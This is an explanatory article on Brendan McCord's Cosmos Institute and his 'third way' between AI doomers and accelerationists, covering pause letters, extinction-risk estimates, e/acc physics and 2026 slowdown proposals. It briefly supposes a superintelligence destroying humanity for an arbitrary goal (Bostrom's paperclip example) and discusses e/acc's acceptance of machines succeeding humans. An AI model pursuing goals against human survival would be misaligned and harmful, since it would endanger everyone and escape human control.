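# Brendan McCord's third way between AI doomers and accelerationists

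## The two camps and the founding of Cosmos, 2022 to 2024

Brendan McCord is an American technology founder who set up the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, that works on artificial intelligence (AI) and human flourishing. Flourishing is an old term in ethics for living well as a human being, which includes using one's own capacities and is more than comfort or wealth. In an essay published around the start of 2024, McCord proposed a "third way" in the argument over AI, which welcomes technical progress but judges it by whether people flourish.

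McCord contrasts his third way with existential pessimism and accelerationism. Existential pessimism is his own label for the view that advanced AI may destroy humanity and that preventing this should come first. Accelerationism is the view that people should develop technology, including AI, as fast as they can. Others made a similar distinction at the time. In a January 2024 article, Ethan Zuckerman, an associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that the power struggle between AI "doomers" and "accelerationists" would define how the technology evolves. "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. Many people called doomers reject both that name and McCord's label.

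### Doomers and accelerationists

Worry that AI could cause human extinction long predates ChatGPT. Nadia Asparouhova's essay *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024) traces it to 2005, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, began to focus on the dangers of AI. For years the subject belonged mainly to two communities: the rationalists, an internet circle devoted to logical thought and the removal of cognitive bias, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. It became a public controversy after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories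 would not, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than a thousand people signed at the outset, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the count later passed 31,000. A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, recorded in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It ranked the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's most cited scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems.

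The accelerationist camp had begun to organise about a year before that. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism. By Asparouhova's account, the idea grew out of late-night voice conversations on Twitter early in the Covid pandemic, many of them between engineers at large technology companies who found their employers timid and bureaucratic. That July Jezos and bayeslord (2022) defended the movement with arguments from physics and markets in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left one of those companies to start a business. By then e/acc had attracted the attention of well-known investors, including Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture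 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On 16 October 2023 Andreessen (2023) argued for acceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long series of statements that mostly begin with "We believe", including one that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. Jones (2023) covered it for Fortune the same afternoon in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*. This version of the position is still known as techno-optimism, the name Andreessen chose.

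Neither camp fits its label well. The people who signed the pause letter said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and they closed by looking forward to "a flourishing future with AI", which is close to the phrase McCord would build an institute on. A commenter on McCord's essay objected that most of the early AI safety researchers had been great optimists. Among the accelerationists, Asparouhova reports that both Jezos and bayeslord repeatedly endorsed work on aligning AI with human welfare. They disliked fear as the main guide to innovation. The two camps disagreed most sharply over how much caution the risks justified and who should have the power to enforce it.

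### From submarines to Socrates

McCord came to this dispute as an engineer with a military background. In *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025), an October 2025 podcast from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, McCord described a mother who raised three children in a "virtue culture" of honour, courage and service, and expecting from about the age of ten to join the military. After a degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCord became a submarine officer and spent 610 days underwater, mostly beneath ice. McCord also earned a degree from Harvard Business School and worked in AI. According to Big Think's profile, *Brendan McCord*, McCord was the principal founder of the US Defense Department's first applied AI organisation and wrote the department's first AI strategy. The investor Joe Lonsdale also credits McCord with the strategy. Both accounts are introductions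 to a contributor or guest, which usually draw on information from the subject, so they are weaker evidence than a document from the department would be.

McCord founded two AI companies that together sold for $400 million, a figure that appears in nearly every account of McCord's life. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Broker Acrisure Acquires Tulco’s Artificial Intelligence Insurance Business* (2020), the Michigan insurance broker Acrisure bought the AI insurance business of a company named Tulco in July 2020, and Bloomberg put the value at $400 million. InsuranceNewsNet's *Acrisure Acquires Tulco’s Artificial Intelligence Insurance Business* adds that McCord would become president of Acrisure's technology group. Given the matching sum and the new job, this was probably the sale, though the reports concern one business and McCord speaks of two. If so, Acrisure paid in shares,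 and the deal was some three and a half years old when McCord wrote that it had happened about two years before.

McCord says the sale and the birth of a second child prompted the question of what it means to live well, which work had crowded out. *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, the Cosmos Institute essay in which McCord set out the third way, opens with this episode. With some help, McCord drew up a philosophy reading list and spent three to four hours a night on it after the children were in bed. McCord had tried philosophy once before, in a single elective at MIT, but the interest hadn't lasted. This time McCord had a practical motive and started with the ancients.

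On the podcast, McCord advises beginners to write down what they believe, and recalls finding the exercise frustrating because it exposed a "cocktail party level understanding" and maxims that did not form a coherent view. Plato's Socrates, who keeps asking simple questions in plain language, offered a way to work on that. McCord also found that reading alone was not enough, and that the texts became clear only in a group. For technologists, McCord particularly recommends the economist Friedrich Hayek, who approached political philosophy through a problem engineers recognise, that of how knowledge is spread across a society.

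McCord concluded from this that technologists as a profession must seek wisdom about life, the mind and society, because without it nobody can ensure that people flourish in a technological age. This is a large step from one person's experience. Many people read Plato and go back to work unchanged, and the essay gives no evidence at this point that philosophical reading leads engineers to build different things. McCord began by trying such reading on others.

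### From a fellowship to an institute

The trial was the Mill Fellowship, which McCord created with the Mercatus Center, a market-economics research centre at George Mason University. It gave successful entrepreneurs time to think about fundamental questions. McCord called them "philosopher-entrepreneurs" and named two in the essay: Zoe Weinberg, formerly of Google's AI division, whose venture ex/ante aims to advance human agency and counter digital authoritarianism; and Jason Zhao, formerly of DeepMind, who was building Story Protocol, a project for creative work on the internet. McCord later settled on the term "philosopher-builder", meaning a technologist who asks what a technology is for as well as how to make it.

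Cosmos was the same idea on a larger scale. When the essay appeared, the institute was still a plan, due to launch "later this year". Its first Founding Fellows included the economist Tyler Cowen of the Mercatus Center, the philosopher Philipp Koralus and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark's inclusion shows how loosely the two camps describe actual people, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement a few months earlier.

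Cosmos formally launched in the first week of September 2024. In *Bridging Philosophy And AI*, an article of 6 September, Majic Predin (2024) wrote that Cosmos had "officially launched this week". In its launch announcement, the Cosmos Institute described itself as a charity under US tax law and promised research, fellowships, grants and teaching, with a new laboratory at Oxford under Koralus. The third-way framing was part of the appeal for at least one early supporter. In The Roots of Progress' *The Cosmos Institute launches*, the blog's author, another Founding Fellow, agreed that pessimism and acceleration should not be the only choices.

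Thirteen months later, Green asked McCord whether the talk of AI as an existential threat was fading. McCord was not sure that it was, and said that part of the motive for founding Cosmos was that both camps held "very reductionist positions on what it means to be human". Reductionist here means treating a person as nothing more than a single feature or quantity. McCord had already made this complaint in other words in the essay, which objects that accelerationists shrink humanity to "a variable in a thermodynamic equation" and rejects any morality that comes down to one currency, whether dollars or "utils" (units of well-being). The launch announcement makes a milder version of the charge, saying that both camps raise important concerns but neglect what human well-being is made of. McCord described this as only part of the motive, however, and the essay begins with a family and a reading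 list, well before it discusses either camp.

### The essay and its date

Much of "Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism: Why Tech Needs a Rational, Humanistic 'Third Way'" is a survey of current thinking about AI. McCord sorts this thinking into schools, places them on a chart that runs from pessimism at the bottom to optimism at the top, and gauges their influence by the money behind them. Vincent Wang-Maścianica, a computer scientist at Oxford, led the mapping, and others helped with the research. McCord presents the result as provisional and jokes that it may be out of date before the reader has finished.

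The rest is a manifesto for an institute that did not yet formally exist. In the last third, McCord writes mostly as "we", lists what Cosmos favours and opposes, and promises a second part about its first projects. R. J. Snell seems right to call it "a manifesto of sorts" in *Ethics Won’t Save Us From AI*, his review for the Fall 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, which also published Asparouhova's history.

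McCord says that reason should act as an umpire between the competing views, and that this requires first stating each side's position as that side understands it. But he is also founding a rival to both sides, which has a purpose only if they lack something, and this affects how far to trust his survey. The reader who defended the optimism of AI safety researchers thought McCord had failed as an umpire, and wrote that people in the field would not recognise themselves in his description.

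The essay was public by 4 January 2024, when Techmeme, a site that collects technology news, listed it. A copy of the entry, *A look at the current AI philosophy landscape* (2024), links to a Techmeme address with the code 240104. The phrase "later this year", about an institute that opened in September 2024, suggests the essay appeared in the first days of January. A reader's comment under the essay describes an article of May 2023 as having come out "earlier this year", which fits the last days of December better, though the reader may not have got used to the new year. But in autumn 2024 Snell and the launch announcement both dated the essay to "earlier this year", so January remains the better guess. Either way, McCord was writing within twelve weeks of Andreessen's manifesto, which the essay quotes, and about seven months after the statement on extinction.

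McCord argues in the essay that neither camp has a positive account of what technology is for. He holds that progress is good but not an end in itself, and that the dangers of AI include catastrophe but also the loss of freedom, dignity and independent judgment. He concludes that technologists should study philosophy, and ask what a good human life consists of, before they decide what to build.

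## McCord's case against existential pessimism

McCord regards existential pessimism as the established philosophy of AI, better developed and better funded than any rival. The Cosmos Institute essay divides it into rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism, three schools that McCord thinks have become thoroughly entangled. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority today. According to McCord, followers of all three fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

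To gauge the camp's influence, McCord first gave a figure of $883 million over ten years, then raised it to about $1.5 billion to include previously unreported gifts. McCord calls this "total economic activity", which could mean grants, salaries, company investment or all of these. Since the correction came from gifts, and McCord's example of a funder is the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the sum probably consists mostly of donations. If so, it is a poor guide to which camp has more power, because accelerationists mostly rely on investment and revenue. It better supports a complaint McCord was still making on the October 2025 podcast with Green, that existential risk had very significant philanthropic backing and human flourishing had far too little.

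### Rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism

McCord traces rationalism to two blogs, Yudkowsky's "sequences" and Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, and objects that it reduces reason to "Bayesian updating with a value function over outcomes". Bayesian updating means starting with a probability for a claim and revising it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. A value function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Someone using both would multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. McCord says this would have been alien to Plato, Aristotle and Kant, but doesn't explain what they would have found missing. Most likely, they would have objected that this method needs values to start from and can't supply them, so it can't help someone decide what is worth wanting.

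That is a limit of the formula, but not necessarily a fault in rationalists, who can argue about values in other ways. RobertM pressed McCord on this in a comment on the Cosmos Institute's launch post on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, asking what a less myopic rationality would look like and which specific failures McCord had observed.

Among longtermists, McCord focuses on the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a mind can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would destroy humanity if that produced more of them. Bostrom also compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that ends human life. McCord doesn't try to refute either argument, but objects that people who concentrate on the extreme case overlook ordinary harms, such as isolation, propaganda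 and the loss of white-collar jobs. McCord adds a subtler harm taken from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, who thought that citizens of a democracy come to defer to impersonal forces instead of a privileged class. A personalised AI that seemed neutral could become such a force, and people who relied on it might lose the strength to form their own judgments.

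McCord also distrusts the remedy. He writes that Bostrom predicts and recommends a centralised, transnational sovereign made possible by AI, under which even a good outcome could reduce human life to the effortless administration of wants. McCord quotes nothing from Bostrom to support this. Bostrom's position has since changed. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) covers a working paper in which Bostrom argues mathematically for cautious acceleration toward superintelligence.

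None of this shows that the danger is small, as RobertM pointed out. He also thought that the average longtermist working on AI risk had probably spent more time on those ordinary problems than 99% of the population, though that is only an impression. McCord's objection works better as a claim about where attention and money should go. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes that argument in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, where he hopes to persuade people to spend more on pressing present-day problems. But how much to spend on preventing extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is, and McCord gives no estimate.

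McCord describes effective altruists as judging actions by their results and counting a unit of well-being the same whether it belongs to you, a child in Africa or someone born seventeen generations from now. He thinks this treats very different goods as interchangeable, such as love within a family, self-sacrifice in war and religious devotion. McCord says the philosopher William MacAskill, whom he calls the movement's chief theorist, leaves the impression that genuine moral problems disappear once someone has worked out the trade-offs. McCord has since charged that some effective altruists would hand moral reasoning itself to AI.

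One of McCord's arguments is weak. McCord asks why, if reason requires us to ignore proximity, the amount of suffering should matter more than its kind. A reader replied in the comments on the Cosmos Institute essay that more suffering is obviously worse, and that anyone with limited resources has to make trade-offs. Most people would agree that two people in pain are a stronger reason to act than one, wherever they live. McCord has a stronger point in asking how anyone could rank grief against hunger on a single scale. The same reader admitted that different kinds of suffering are hard to compare, but said that effective altruists at least try. RobertM added that few of them are strict utilitarians about impartiality, and that much of the purpose of effective altruism is to reason about competing ends.

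### A tiny chance of an infinite loss

McCord charges that effective altruism, applied to AI, treats even a tiny probability of doom as an infinite expected loss, because the loss it multiplies that probability by is infinite. Every finite concern then looks trivial beside AI, and people who are good with symbols can imagine themselves as the saviours of humanity.

This resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes it rational to believe in God. The equation is even odder than McCord suggests, because a 50% chance of infinite loss has the same expected value as a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone who took it literally couldn't say that cutting the risk from the first to the second was an improvement.

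The case for caution doesn't need it, however. If there is a 10% risk that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. At a 1% risk, it is 80 million. A measure that lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. The calculation doesn't rely on infinities or future generations. The two sides would still have to argue about whether 10% is anywhere near right.

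People who work on AI safety tend to give probabilities of this ordinary size. RobertM had never met anyone in the field who put the risk of extinction below 1%, and said most estimates ran from 5% to about 99.5%. These estimates rest on specific arguments about how capable future systems will be and what they will be motivated to do, and RobertM wished McCord had answered those arguments. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that doesn't mention McCord, reports that people in AI safety give similar estimates for the next ten years, such as 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Its author would guess perhaps 1%, and notes that insiders' figures may run high because people who find the evidence for imminent extinction convincing take jobs trying to prevent it, while the unconvinced do other work. People often reason about chances as small as 1%, which is about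 the share of people in the United States who are in prison or jail at any moment.

A commenter under that post defended a narrower version of the charge. Some longtermists value preventing extinction mainly because an enormous number of people might live later. The tiny probability in their reasoning is the chance of such a vast future, and a high near-term risk of extinction makes that chance even smaller. McCord is partly criticizing this view, since his essay says that effective altruists' premises make saving humanity in the infinite future the most important task. The comparison with Pascal has some force against this view but none against the argument from 800 million deaths.

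### Pessimists who expected utopia

RobertM's comment is the fullest known reply to McCord from the safety side. A second LessWrong reader agreed with much of it and asked McCord to explain what was wrong with particular arguments by safety researchers, since a rejection of AI risk seemed to have shaped the institute's approach. McCord thanked another reader in the thread for a suggestion about psychology, but the thread contains no answer to either critic.

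The critic who defended the optimism of early safety researchers in the essay's comments also called many of them techno-utopians, then and now. McCord's own account of rationalism supports this, because it describes people who hope to overcome suffering and death. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an article hostile to both movements, places effective altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies, with their main difference being how they assess existential risk. So "pessimism" better describes this camp's forecast about one technology than its outlook on life. McCord's claim that the camp has no positive vision is also hard to maintain, because many of its members have one. His real objection is to the content of that vision, since a very long life without pain could still fall short of flourishing.

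Commenters also thought McCord had treated unequal camps as equals. One accused the essay of "enlightened centrism" and contrasted a movement that tries to find the truth with one that openly advocates memetic warfare. Another said that effective altruists had a fifteen-year record and had put billions of dollars to good use, while e/acc had nothing comparable. The charge of centrism is only half right, because McCord says outright that the third way shares the accelerationists' optimism "in key respects". But judging between the camps also requires deciding whose factual claims are correct, and McCord never says which side is right about the likelihood of catastrophe.

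### Catastrophe and gradual reform

McCord concedes that catastrophe is a real concern. The essay sympathizes with people who worry about it and supports constructive work on all perceived risks, including threats to the human species. In October 2025, McCord repeated that high stakes call for careful thought. Johnathan Bi, who has hosted seminars for Cosmos, is less cautious. Introducing an interview with McCord in *The one thing you must never outsource*, Bi writes that the real risk "isn't extinction" but people turning into "mindless sheep".

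McCord resists drastic action in the name of safety. The essay contrasts two Greek words for order, *taxis* for order designed from above and *kosmos* for order that grows from below. McCord prefers *kosmos* because he thinks human reason is too limited to foresee or fully control a technology's long-term effects. He therefore argues that people should make small, decentralised changes that let them learn as they go, and should weigh any danger against the harm that a world state or other authoritarian controls would do. The Cosmos Institute launch post extends this concern to milder measures, warning that governance schemes inspired by fears about AI safety can "subtly erode" people's freedom to act.

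This is sensible advice for mistakes that people can survive and correct, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. RobertM also noticed a tension in the appeal to humility. McCord must believe that the third way will have better consequences than its rivals, and so cannot also hold that consequences are too hard to reason about.

### A pause after 2024

McCord takes a firmer line in the September 2024 launch post than in the essay. He writes that hitting the pause button is "not only impossible in an open society but also unwise", and asks readers to imagine the loss if people had paused before Darwin or Einstein. The comparison is poor because the 2023 pause letter concerned only the most powerful AI systems, not science in general, and the theory of natural selection posed no risk of killing everyone.

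By 2026 many more people in the industry were willing to consider slowing down. On 9 July the AI Futures Project (2026), a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, released *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look*, *Plan A* calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China. AI companies would publish everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The plan doesn't fit neatly into either of McCord's two kinds of order. Governments would impose the slowdown from above, but one of the plan's aims is to spread power across more companies and countries.

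The July plan mostly bears on whether a slowdown would be "unwise". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the plan for a podcast, say that economic growth would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. If that forecast is right, a slowdown would do much less harm than the loss of a Darwin. The plan's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and argued that people must avoid the risks if they want the abundance. The plan gives McCord's critics little help on whether a slowdown is "impossible", because its authors told Axios that they were recommending what would be good even if their audience probably wouldn't listen.

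Staff and leaders of the laboratories have since supported something similar. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. According to posts that thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most signatories still wanted AI to improve medicine and science but objected to superintelligence arriving within a year or so. In September Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, considers the appeal dubious but reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported it and that the White House resisted it. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping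 that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* covers a note in which Altman and Pachocki accepted slowing frontier development "when needed". In November Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to capability.

The November proposal, too, is mainly evidence against the claim that restraint is "unwise". Altman and Brockman have a lot to gain from speed, so their support for limits is some evidence that restraint is prudent, although leading companies can also benefit from rules that hold back competitors. The proposal is only slight evidence against the claim that restraint is "impossible", since proposing limits is much easier than getting every laboratory to keep them.

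Research on how a pause could work provides better evidence on that half of the claim. Justin Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, describes a report by a group led by the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group proposes to stop making chips that can train advanced models, and gradually to replace existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. They conclude that a pause of at least ten years is feasible if world leaders would prefer one, provided that others paused too or that cheating would be detected in reasonable time. In an interview introduced by Reed, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, says he thinks fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it, but adds that the heads of the laboratories don't want to hear this. So a pause looks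 technically possible, and the doubt is about political will. McCord's phrase "in an open society" may refer to this doubt, though it isn't explained in the launch post.

McCord appears not to have commented publicly on the July plan or the November proposal. McCord came closest on the 2025 podcast, noting, without taking a side, that Bengio and others had called for "red lines" in the same week that a US official rejected global governance of AI. That same month the Cosmos Institute (2025) published *Technocalvinism*, an article written with Luke Drago. It argues that "differential tech development", the deliberate advance of some technologies ahead of others, is achievable. That position is hard to reconcile with the claim that an open society cannot pause a particular technology.

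## What McCord accepts and rejects in accelerationism

McCord accepts far more of accelerationism than of existential pessimism. McCord disagrees with accelerationists mainly about what progress is for and whether markets can guide it without help. The 2024 essay had two kinds of accelerationist writing to answer. Andreessen defends technology for what it does for people, while the founders of e/acc derive the case for acceleration from physics. McCord's criticisms apply much more to e/acc than to Andreessen.

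### Andreessen's techno-capital machine

Andreessen begins with economic growth, which he thinks has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. He trusts markets to direct it, and calls the market economy a "discovery machine". When something is scarce, its price rises, entrepreneurs see a chance to profit, and their competition brings the price back down. Nobody has to understand the whole economy for this to work. Here Andreessen relies on Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among millions of people and that no central planner could gather it.

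Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. As firms specialise, prices fall and buyers have money left for other things, which entrepreneurs then invent, and the cycle starts again. Andreessen thinks it need never end, because human wants are infinite. Its main inputs are intelligence and energy, so AI would speed it up enormously. He hopes for a thousandfold increase in energy use and a world population of 50 billion or more. To show that the public shares in the gains, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. But Nordhaus was measuring past innovations, and the split could be different for AI if a few companies end up owning most of it.

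### The physics behind e/acc

Jezos and bayeslord start with the origin of life. They describe living things as matter that has arranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings and use it to survive and reproduce, a process the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder. In their view, evolution is one case of this tendency, and intelligence is a faster one because a clever animal can find new food without waiting for its species to evolve. They see companies and states as larger organisms of the same sort, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever companies and states use them best. They therefore think people should help the process along.

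The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem associated with the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process run backwards. If the process produces an amount of entropy S, in suitable units, it is e^S times as likely to happen forwards as in reverse. For S = 10 the ratio is about 22,000, and for a burning log it is so large that nobody has ever seen ash turn back into wood. But the theorem doesn't compare two different futures, such as ones with and without a galactic civilisation. Which future is more likely also depends on what the world can reach from its present state. So the physics explains why some changes are hard to undo, but not why the universe should favour energy-hungry civilisations. Verdon, the man behind Jezos, told the physicist Steve Hsu in a 2026 interview that he hoped to formalise his ideas in peer-reviewed papers.

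The practical advice of e/acc relies more on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to societies. They think many competing experiments will cope with change better than a single plan, and that regulators suppress variety to make society easier to control. Hsu raised the obvious safety objection with Verdon, that people could keep all the variety except the small chance of a disaster. Verdon answered that anyone who cuts off the extreme outcomes also loses the breakthroughs. That would follow if nobody could tell disasters from breakthroughs beforehand, but people often can, at least roughly. Governments, for example, restrict work with smallpox without stopping the rest of medicine.

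### Common ground

McCord accepts most of Andreessen's economics. In the Cosmos Institute essay, McCord credits science and classical liberalism (the tradition of individual rights, limited government and free markets) with longer lives and less poverty. McCord also agrees that markets use scattered knowledge and turn self-interest to the common good without a master planner. McCord calls for "decentralized, evolutionary, and adaptive" reform, and two of those three adjectives match Andreessen's description of the market, quoted earlier in the essay.

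McCord also shares Andreessen's belief that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it. McCord's wording is almost identical to a passage by the physicist David Deutsch that Andreessen quotes near the end of the manifesto, though McCord doesn't mention Deutsch.

Andreessen and Verdon also agree with McCord that a pleasant life is not enough, though McCord doesn't acknowledge this. Andreessen shares his worry about a life of effortlessly satisfied wants. He names Nietzsche's Last Man, a comfortable creature with no ambition, among his enemies, and says a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". Verdon complains that a morality of maximum pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs.

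### Progress as an end in itself

McCord accuses accelerationists of treating economic growth and technological progress as "the sole ends of human life". This is unfair to Andreessen, who says that he concentrates on material things to widen people's choice of how to live, and that abundance leaves more room for religion and politics. He even endorses *eudaimonia* through *arete*, which he translates as "flourishing through excellence", an ideal very close to McCord's own. Andreessen claims that everything good is "downstream of growth", but people can believe that and still value growth for what it brings.

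McCord has a better argument when he asks what people should do with godlike powers once they have them. Andreessen admits that machines take some choices away from people, but thinks the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. McCord has good reason to doubt this, because wealth gives people more options without giving them practice in choosing. Someone who let an AI pick a job, a home and a circle of friends might have better options than any earlier generation but be worse at weighing them. Neither Andreessen nor McCord offers evidence on whether most people would use AI this way.

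The accusation fits Verdon. He said in the Hsu interview that "the ultimate good" is a civilisation's total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying the energy it uses by the intelligence it gets from each unit of energy. He advises young people to choose the work that would do most to raise humanity's energy use. Verdon wants a physical measure because he thinks ordinary words hide bad assumptions and that pleasure and pain are unreliable signals of whether an organism will survive. But a quantity can be easy to measure and still not be worth maximising. A reader of the 2022 notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Energy is also a single measure of morality, like the dollars and utils that McCord rejects. It suits Verdon's business, since his company designs energy-efficient AI chips, although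 he says he moved into that business because of his philosophy.

### Rights and limited government

McCord says accelerationists have kept the markets of classical liberalism but dropped its "moral architecture". Locke and Montesquieu relied on natural rights and constitutional government to guide progress, whereas accelerationists treat the techno-capital machine as almost self-governing.

Andreessen counts authoritarianism among his enemies and says that strong liberal democracies protect liberty. But he relies mainly on competition to restrain the powerful, and states that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. That is hard to reconcile with Standard Oil, which came to control about 90% of American oil refining in a lightly regulated market. He quotes Adam Smith on the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, but leaves out the duty to administer justice that Smith gave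 to government. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) rejected Andreessen's claim that his philosophy is material and not political. Meyer was right about the politics at least, since leaving powerful companies to the market is a political decision.

Verdon says more than Andreessen about limits on power. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, he wants artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) to arrive quickly but stay beyond the control of any single company or government. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, because whoever was far ahead could predict and dominate everyone else. To prevent this, he favours open-source AI and personal AI systems that people own. He would extend the American right of free speech to machine-generated speech and add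 a right to computing power modelled on the right to bear arms. He used to oppose all central control, but now thinks some balance is necessary and that governments might set a few general rules, though he wants no AI regulation for now.

These proposals are closer to Locke than McCord's description of e/acc would suggest, but Verdon's physics gives them little support. By his own account, intelligence wins resources that can be used to build more intelligence, so whoever is ahead should tend to pull further ahead. And a measure of progress that adds up energy gives the same total whether one company controls the energy or a billion people do. Keeping power dispersed would probably take courts, elections and competition law. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a post written after a conversation with Altman, also argues for distributing the power of AI. It attributes the survival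 of the United States to checks and balances, and says no AI model's good personality can replace the democratic process. This is much closer to McCord's idea of liberalism than to Andreessen's.

### A step in evolution

McCord's most serious charge is that e/acc reduces people to "a link in an evolutionary chain" and would let something else take over from them. The founders' words support this charge. Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos calls himself a post-humanist who expects consciousness to move into machines to reach the stars. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes an early e/acc manifesto calling the universe "an optimization process", a phrase McCord uses against the movement. In a post that Reason reproduces, Jezos claims to be building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us".

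Hsu asked Verdon about people who would reject any future without human beings, however good it was in other ways. Verdon replied that evolution had given them this preference and that they should try to see the whole contest from outside. He compared those who find e/acc too little concerned with humans to the people who attacked Galileo. But Galileo's opponents were wrong about the position of the Earth, while parents who want their children and grandchildren to survive are not making a factual mistake, even if evolution explains why they want it.

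Some critics go too far in the other direction. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on LessWrong, rejects the accusation that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness. It says the disagreement is over his confidence that evolution will weed out intelligent machines that have no inner experience, which nobody can yet know. Verdon also wants AI to lengthen human lives, and thinks people have barely begun to explore what human biology can do. He doesn't want humanity to disappear, but his principles give him little reason to object if something more capable replaces it.

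Andreessen, by contrast, calls people "the ultimate resource" and wants many more of them. He borrowed the techno-capital machine from Land but reversed its meaning. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes humanity as only a temporary host for capital, while Andreessen says of the machine, "It serves us." McCord reads the manifesto's "supermen" as a new kind of being, but under that heading Andreessen recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork. McCord also warns of a "posthuman species of cybernetic beings", but the "cybernetic systems" Andreessen describes are companies and networks.

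McCord had some excuse for grouping Andreessen with other accelerationists, because Andreessen lists Jezos, bayeslord and Land among the "patron saints" of his movement. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* also groups them together, accusing e/acc of subordinating human dignity to technology and finding the impulse most clearly in Andreessen's manifesto. McCord is more careful in the body of his essay, where he separates accelerationists who see people as mere products of nature from those, like Andreessen, who see AI as a tool. But in the opening summary he says all accelerationists want to free AI from human guidance.

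### Enemies and memes

McCord fears that accelerationists, intent on defeating their enemies, could come to treat reason as another obstacle and fall into misology, the hatred of argument. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and he praises free inquiry. Yet he also describes his opponents as "captured" by zombie ideas and sick with resentment, and says that holding back AI that could have prevented deaths is a form of murder. Someone who thinks of critics this way is less likely to learn from their arguments.

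Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that he took an extreme position on purpose, because Twitter rewarded violent agreement and disagreement, and few people read nuanced posts. He called this a "memetic war" for space in people's minds, which would then affect policy. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman notes that members of the movement often call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for deceleration.

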